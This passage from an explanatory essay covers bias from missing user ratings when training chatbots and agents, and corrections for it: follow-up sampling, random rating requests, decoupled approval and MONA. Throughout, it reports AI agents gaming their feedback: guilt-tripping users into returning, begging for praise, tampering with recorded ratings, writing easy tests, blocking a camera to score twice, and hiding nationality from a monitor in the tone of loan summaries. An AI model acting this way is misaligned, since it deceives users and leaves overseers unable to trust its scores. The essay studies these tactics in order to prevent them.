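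| Rewards hidden | Complete data | Bridge function | Inverse weighting | Hidden rewards ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 |

The figures for complete data fall because the policy under evaluation gives lower doses when the previous reward is missing. The bridge function was the most accurate correction at every level, but with 80% hidden, its estimate was more than twice the correct value. Its standard error was only 0.03, so the output would not have revealed the problem. The test conditions were also favourable, because each patient's recorded state included the organ-failure score, and the next state therefore contained most of what the method needed to work out the hidden reward. Chatbot developers have much weaker clues to missing ratings and often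 lack more than 95% of them.

### Shadow variables with an agent that adapts

An agent that learns to influence its ratings can break these assumptions. Cursor discarded Composer's broken tool calls, so they had no chance of receiving a score. A bridge function needs some scored examples of each outcome, so it could not have estimated what those calls were worth.

The method also assumes that the policy that collected the data didn't react to missing ratings, although the policy being evaluated can, like the cautious doctor in the sepsis test. A chatbot that asks again when a user ignores its first request violates this assumption. The developer could try to fix this by recording earlier silence as part of the situation. But the next situation would then include whether the last rating was missing, so the whole situation could no longer serve as the shadow variable. The developer would have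 to find some part of it that silence doesn't affect.

Users can cause a similar problem on their own. Keen users may be more likely both to leave a rating and to return. If 80% of all satisfied users return, but 95% of those who leave a rating do, the developer learns the wrong bridge function. With 65% of all users returning, estimated satisfaction would be (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 54%, instead of the true 70%.

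An agent can also influence the shadow variable directly. Suppose a companion chatbot starts making users feel guilty about leaving, and this raises the return rate of dissatisfied users from 30% to 60%. Now 740 of its 1,000 users return, and the old bridge function gives 740 × 1.4 − 260 × 0.6 = 880 satisfied users, although there are still only 700. The general method learns a separate bridge function for each action, so it could account for the guilt-inducing messages if the developer logged them as a distinct action and the old data contained enough rated examples, but a new tactic has no such examples. Learning a new bridge function after the update would bring the estimate back to 70%, but the gap between the two return rates would have shrunk from 50 points to 20, making the estimate more sensitive to errors. A five-point error in the return rate of dissatisfied users would have shifted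 the original estimate by about 3 points but could shift the new one by as much as 10.

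## Collection designs that the agent cannot steer

An agent that influences its ratings can undermine the assumptions behind any statistical correction. A developer can avoid part of this problem by choosing which cases are judged, who judges them and when, either at random or with a system separate from the rated agent. Every case must also count, either because someone judged it or because a random sample represents it. Cursor followed this second rule when it began to keep Composer's broken tool calls in the data as failures.

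The agent must not know in advance which cases someone will judge, or it could do good work only in those. The simplest safeguard is to pick the cases at random after the agent has finished.

### Following up silent users

In the 1,000-conversation example, 14 users leave a good rating, 18 leave a bad one and 968 stay silent. Suppose the developer contacts a random 100 of the silent users and all of them answer. If m is the share of these 100 who are satisfied, the estimate for everyone is

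(14 + 968 × m) / 1,000

Since 686 of the 968 silent users are satisfied, m averages 70.9% and the estimate averages 70%, the true figure. The estimate's standard error is 0.968 × √(0.709 × 0.291 / 100), or about 4.4 percentage points. This method is called two-phase sampling, and Tourangeau's *Science and survey management* traces it to Hansen and Hurwitz (1946).

Unlike reweighting, two-phase sampling doesn't require the developer to know why users stayed silent. It also works if the chatbot starts asking for ratings after good conversations. The chatbot then gets 70 good ratings and 18 bad ones, and 630 of the 912 silent users are satisfied. The estimate still averages 70%, because the follow-up sample represents whoever stayed silent.

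A hundred answers per chatbot are not enough to rank similar chatbots. If one satisfies 70% of its users and another 60%, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors when the developer follows up with 100 silent users of each. With 400 of each, the difference is about 3.1 standard errors.

Bias returns if only some of the 100 answer. Suppose all the dissatisfied users answer but only half of the satisfied ones do. The developer then gets about 65 answers, 55% of them positive, and the estimate falls to 54.5%. This is closer to the truth than the 43.75% from voluntary ratings, but still 15 points too low. The worst-case bounds narrow from 1.4% to 98.2% without a follow-up to about 36% to 70% with 65 answers. If 95 of the 100 answered, the bounds would be less than five points apart.

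Survey organisations often change their approach when they follow up with nonrespondents. The American Community Survey contacted households by post, then by telephone, and finally sent interviewers to a subsample of those that still had not responded. Groves and Heeringa argue, as Tourangeau describes it, that collecting more data in any one way eventually stops changing the estimates, so reaching different people requires a different method or a larger incentive.

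Following up the people most likely to respond can make the bias worse. The US National Survey of Family Growth concentrated the last phase of one round on areas with many open cases and people who seemed likely to respond. This reduced the cost of each interview, but Tourangeau warns that it may bring in more people like those who had already responded. A chatbot developer would risk the same mistake by following up only its most active users.

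### Random requests for ratings

A platform can also ask randomly chosen users for ratings instead of waiting for users to volunteer them. Suppose it asks after a random 10% of the 1,000 conversations, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both respond half the time. The developer can expect 35 good ratings and 15 bad ones, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 70%. The developer has to keep these ratings separate from voluntary ones, or the selection bias returns.

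The chance that the platform asks for a rating can vary between conversations, as long as the developer knows it. For example, the platform could ask after 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of those that end in an error, then weight the ratings by 100 and 10 respectively. This collects more ratings of suspicious conversations without distorting the average.

If people respond equally often whatever the agent did, requesting ratings at random also removes the agent's incentive to avoid hard tasks, because the same share of cases is then rated for every action.

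The platform should also choose when to request a rating, so that the agent can't wait until a user is pleased. The experiments by Jung and colleagues show that companies can randomise this timing on a large scale.

If the platform requests ratings at random, the agent can't influence whom it asks or when, but it can still influence whether users answer. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and 50% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied ones respond. Measured satisfaction is then 66%. The agent could raise this by telling satisfied users that it would really help if they answered any survey they receive. If their response rate rose to 80%, measured satisfaction would be 75.7%. Requests inside the product also miss people who have stopped using it.

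### Paid reference panels

A developer can reach former users by recruiting a panel at random and paying its members to rate every case the developer assigns. In the earlier example of programmers and students, if a panel of the original users kept testing the chatbot, its average would still be 75% in the third round, compared with 80.8% among the remaining users.

When a developer recruits a panel, matching it to the population's known characteristics is a poor substitute for choosing people at random. The commercial panel in Chooi's election study was matched in this way and was still biased. Axios–Ipsos, which recruited at random by post, came much closer to the true vaccine uptake than the far larger Facebook survey.

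With a good panel, the agent cannot steer who rates, when they rate or, if nearly everyone completes the work, whether a rating arrives. But people who know they are on a panel may use a chatbot differently, and if the agent can recognise their conversations, it can behave differently in them. Panel members can also judge a random sample of other people's conversations, though they may not know what the original user wanted. They are as open to flattery as anyone else, so the developer still needs a way to check their judgements against facts.

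### Comparisons that the platform starts

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies how developers can learn from such comparisons. The platform decides when to ask. A user who ignores the question gives no information about either response, so a response that discourages complaints about itself gains no advantage over the other.

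Selection can still change which response wins overall. Suppose a chatbot's users are half programmers and half students, and response style A is preferred by 80% of the programmers and 30% of the students. Style A would win 55% of comparisons if everyone answered, but it wins only 42.5% if 10% of programmers and 30% of students answer. Comparisons also can't show whether both responses are bad, and they reward flattery if users like it.

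Another problem is that users may click without reading. Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, A and B. If μ is the share of comparisons that A should win and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, then

P(user prefers A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If option A should beat option B 70% of the time, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time, while a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The developer can estimate each user's attentiveness from their past choices and drop the choices of inattentive users. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the remaining data.

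Clicks alone can't always separate users' attentiveness from the quality of the models. Cai and Li point out that users pick A 60% of the time if they are fully attentive and A should win 60% of comparisons, but also if their attentiveness is 0.2 and A should always win. They suggest that experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, the share of comparisons A should win. With 50 labels and a true μ of 60%, the standard error would be about 7 points. If the estimate were one standard error too high, at 67%, a user who picks A 56% of the time would be assigned an attentiveness of 0.35 instead of 0.6.

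The filter can also introduce selection bias, because students who like the two models equally would look careless and the developer would drop their choices. Cai and Li recognise that the method's assumptions can fail when users ask different kinds of questions, and they suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account.

### Decoupled approval

An agent's action can distort the rating of that same action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed that the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step, carry out one, and have a supervisor rate the other. Training then changes the probability of the rated action according to its rating.

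Let δ(k) be the supervisor's true approval of k, and let c be the amount that carrying out a adds to whatever rating is recorded. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)]

The distortion c disappears because it is independent of k, and an equal push on every action cancels out.

Suppose a chatbot can either answer normally, with a true approval of 0.7, or beg for praise, with a true approval of 0.6. Begging adds 0.2 to any rating the user gives next. If users rate what the chatbot did, begging gets 0.8 and the normal answer gets 0.7, so training favours begging. With decoupled approval, if the chatbot begs half the time, the ratings of both actions rise by 0.1 on average. The normal answer then gets 0.8 and begging gets 0.7, so training favours the normal answer.

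The same reasoning applies to missing ratings. If begging changes the response rate but not which k the user is willing to rate, every k gains or loses the same share of its ratings, so the direction of training stays the same.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move to give itself a better rating. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

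| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard method with ratings the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling cut tampering to the level of an agent that had no reason to tamper. However, most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from replacing rewards with approval of single actions, because the agent then gained nothing by seeking future opportunities to tamper. A second version, based on a different learning algorithm, reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The results are averages of two training runs, and the supervisor was a program with accurate information about which actions were good.

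Real supervisors would find this harder, because they have to judge an action that nobody carried out by imagining its consequences. The proof also assumes that the executed action distorts every rating equally. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the ratings of actions like themselves. Suppose begging persuades users that begging is good, adding 0.3 to the rating of begging and nothing to that of a normal answer. Begging would then be rated higher than the normal answer once the chatbot begs more than a third of the time.

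Decoupled approval protects against the agent's influence on when and whether an action gets rated, as long as the distortion doesn't depend on the action under review. It protects against influence on who rates only if the possible raters would rank the actions the same way.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

An agent can also prepare a good rating several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by training each step only on its own score, so that an action earns nothing from rewards that arrive later. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

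immediate reward + overseer's approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds all the expected later rewards instead of the approval. The abbreviation MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests that poor code could pass. With MONA and the same rewards, the model's recorded score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

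In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided which to accept. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely detected this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

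The third experiment comes closest to showing an agent avoid a rating. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole in a small simulated grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original project's published data, an agent with ordinary training used this trick in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

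These results used approval calculated from the intended behaviour. When Heath replaced it with a trained model's predictions, the best version still never blocked the camera to score twice, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, which is plausible because this run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. But an agent that usually fails the task gives little evidence that learned approval is safe.

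The source of the approval also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish each case and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because that helped the fixed model make the rewarded decision. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out.

Approving an agent's actions before their outcomes are known conflicts with Liang and colleagues' proposal to show judges the outcome before they rate a chatbot's advice. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes gives agents a reason to arrange those outcomes over several steps. Waiting for the outcome seems safer when the chatbot can't change it, as with whether a television has 8K resolution. The case for early approval is stronger when an agent writes its own tests, because it can then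 influence the outcome.

MONA removes the reward for early steps that change who rates later, when or whether. If a companion chatbot tells a sad story to make the user feel guilty about leaving ten messages later, the user's later reaction adds nothing to the story's reward. But MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to influence the feedback, as with Composer's broken tool calls or a flattering answer. It also stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

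### What eBay and Airbnb learned

Online marketplaces have tried on a large scale to account for buyers who leave no rating. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, proposed scoring eBay sellers by the number of positive ratings divided by all sales, so that silent buyers count against the seller. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive one negative rating, but one gets 80 positive ratings and the other 60. They score 98.8% and 98.4% on the usual measure, which leaves out silent buyers, but 80% and 60% on the new one.

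In a large experiment, eBay used this score to promote better sellers in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site. This is good evidence that buyers' silence contained information about quality. But the sellers couldn't see the score, so they had little opportunity to raise it by asking satisfied customers for ratings. Hiding a score from an AI agent doesn't protect it in the same way, because training reinforces whatever raises the score even if the agent never sees it.

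From 2014 to 2016, Airbnb tested paying guests for reviews in an experiment with about 655,000 properties that had none (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021, *More Reviews May Not Help*). When a guest hadn't left a review about eight or nine days after a stay, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the properties, the reminder offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review.

The coupon offer raised the share of these guests who left a review from 24.17% to 37.01%, and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. If guests who would have left a review anyway gave the same ratings, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars. The coupon therefore reduced selection bias, but 63% of the guests still left no review. Stays without a review were more likely to have led to a complaint than stays with one, so the coupon seems to have added reviews of mediocre stays but missed many of the worst.

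Better ratings did not improve Airbnb's results. An extra review increased a property's bookings by 9.1% over 120 days, but the stays were shorter, and Fradkin and Holtz found no detectable gain in nights or revenue. Complaints by later guests did not fall, and those guests booked slightly fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, an average of 5.51 compared with 5.59.

One reason is that most properties soon got a review anyway. About 73% of those without the coupon offer eventually got a review, compared with 78% of those with it. Another is that Airbnb showed star ratings only after three reviews and rounded the average to the nearest half star, which hid most of the difference. Neither reason applies to a developer that trains directly on individual ratings, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of extra ratings for training. It is stronger evidence that many people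 still don't leave a rating when offered a moderate payment.

Another Airbnb experiment hid hosts' and guests' reviews from each other until both had written one or the deadline had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that this led people to write more reviews, retaliate less and give lower ratings. Hiding the reviews did not help guests avoid bad properties either. A chatbot developer could similarly hide a user's rating from the agent during the conversation, so that the agent can't respond to criticism by pressing the user to change the rating.

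### Warning signs to monitor

A developer can use a small random sample of ratings to check a much larger number of voluntary ones. In the 1,000-conversation example, voluntary ratings are 26 points lower than random ones, but 9.5 points higher if the chatbot starts asking for ratings after good conversations. A change in this gap from one version to the next is a better warning than its size, since a constant gap may only reflect users' habits. If both kinds of rating rise together, better work or persuasion is a more likely explanation than selection.

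Response rates are easier to track. The developer should measure them separately for each version of the agent and each kind of behaviour, such as edits, questions, refusals and failed tool calls. The total response rate can stay the same when a chatbot both solicits praise and deters complaints, because the extra praise can offset the missing complaints. The developer should also track the share of cases that end in each behaviour, because an agent that avoids edits may still get the usual response rate on the few it makes.

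The response rate alone is a limited guide to bias. Brick and Tourangeau reanalysed 955 estimates of bias from the studies that Groves and Peytcheva had collected. A study's response rate had a correlation of −0.19 with the relative bias of individual estimates, and one as strong as −0.55 with the study's average bias in some versions of the analysis. Differences between studies accounted for only 21% to 40% of the variation in bias, so a change in the response rate deserves attention but can't show how wrong a particular score is.

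The R-indicator is misleading at low response rates, so the standard deviation of the propensities divided by their mean is a more useful measure of representativeness. If programmers rate 1% of conversations and casual users 5%, and the groups are equally large, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the mean is 0.03, so the ratio is 0.67. Multiplying this ratio by the standard deviation of the ratings gives the largest bias that the difference in propensities could cause. Like the R-indicator, the ratio covers only what the developer has recorded.

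The developer should keep these warning signs out of the reward. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen. When they penalised a new agent for setting off the detector, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, including 46% of all episodes in which the detector did not end the episode. A warning sign is more likely to remain useful if the developer uses it to decide whether to release or investigate a model.

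### Cost, privacy and survey fatigue

Detecting small changes takes many random ratings. If about 70% of users are satisfied, detecting a five-point difference between two versions at two standard errors takes roughly 700 random ratings of each. Cursor updates Composer as often as every five hours, so it could need more than 3,000 ratings a day. A developer could collect fewer random ratings each day by doing so continuously and comparing longer periods, but a harmful change would then stay in use longer before anyone noticed.

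Payment also goes to people who would have responded anyway. For every 100 guests who received Airbnb's offer, 37 earned a coupon, but the offer produced only about 13 extra reviews. The coupons' face value therefore came to about $72 per extra review, though the real cost was lower if some guests never used theirs.

Following up with a user who doesn't respond requires a way to contact them and a record that links them to a conversation. Reading the conversation is even more intrusive, especially if a paid panel does it. To measure average satisfaction, a developer needs only each rating, the model version and the probability that the platform would ask for the rating, not the text of the conversation. Training a reward model does require the text, so users should be able to give a rating without letting the developer train on their conversation. Anyone who declines counts as nonresponse,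 which the developer has to report and can't treat as consent.

People may stop answering if they get too many requests for feedback. A platform that requests feedback after a fixed share of conversations sends the most requests to heavy users. It could instead ask each user about one randomly chosen conversation a month. If a user has 20 conversations that month, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, so the developer gives the answer a weight of 20. The platform also has to limit the agent's own requests for feedback, because users who tire of those may ignore the random ones too.
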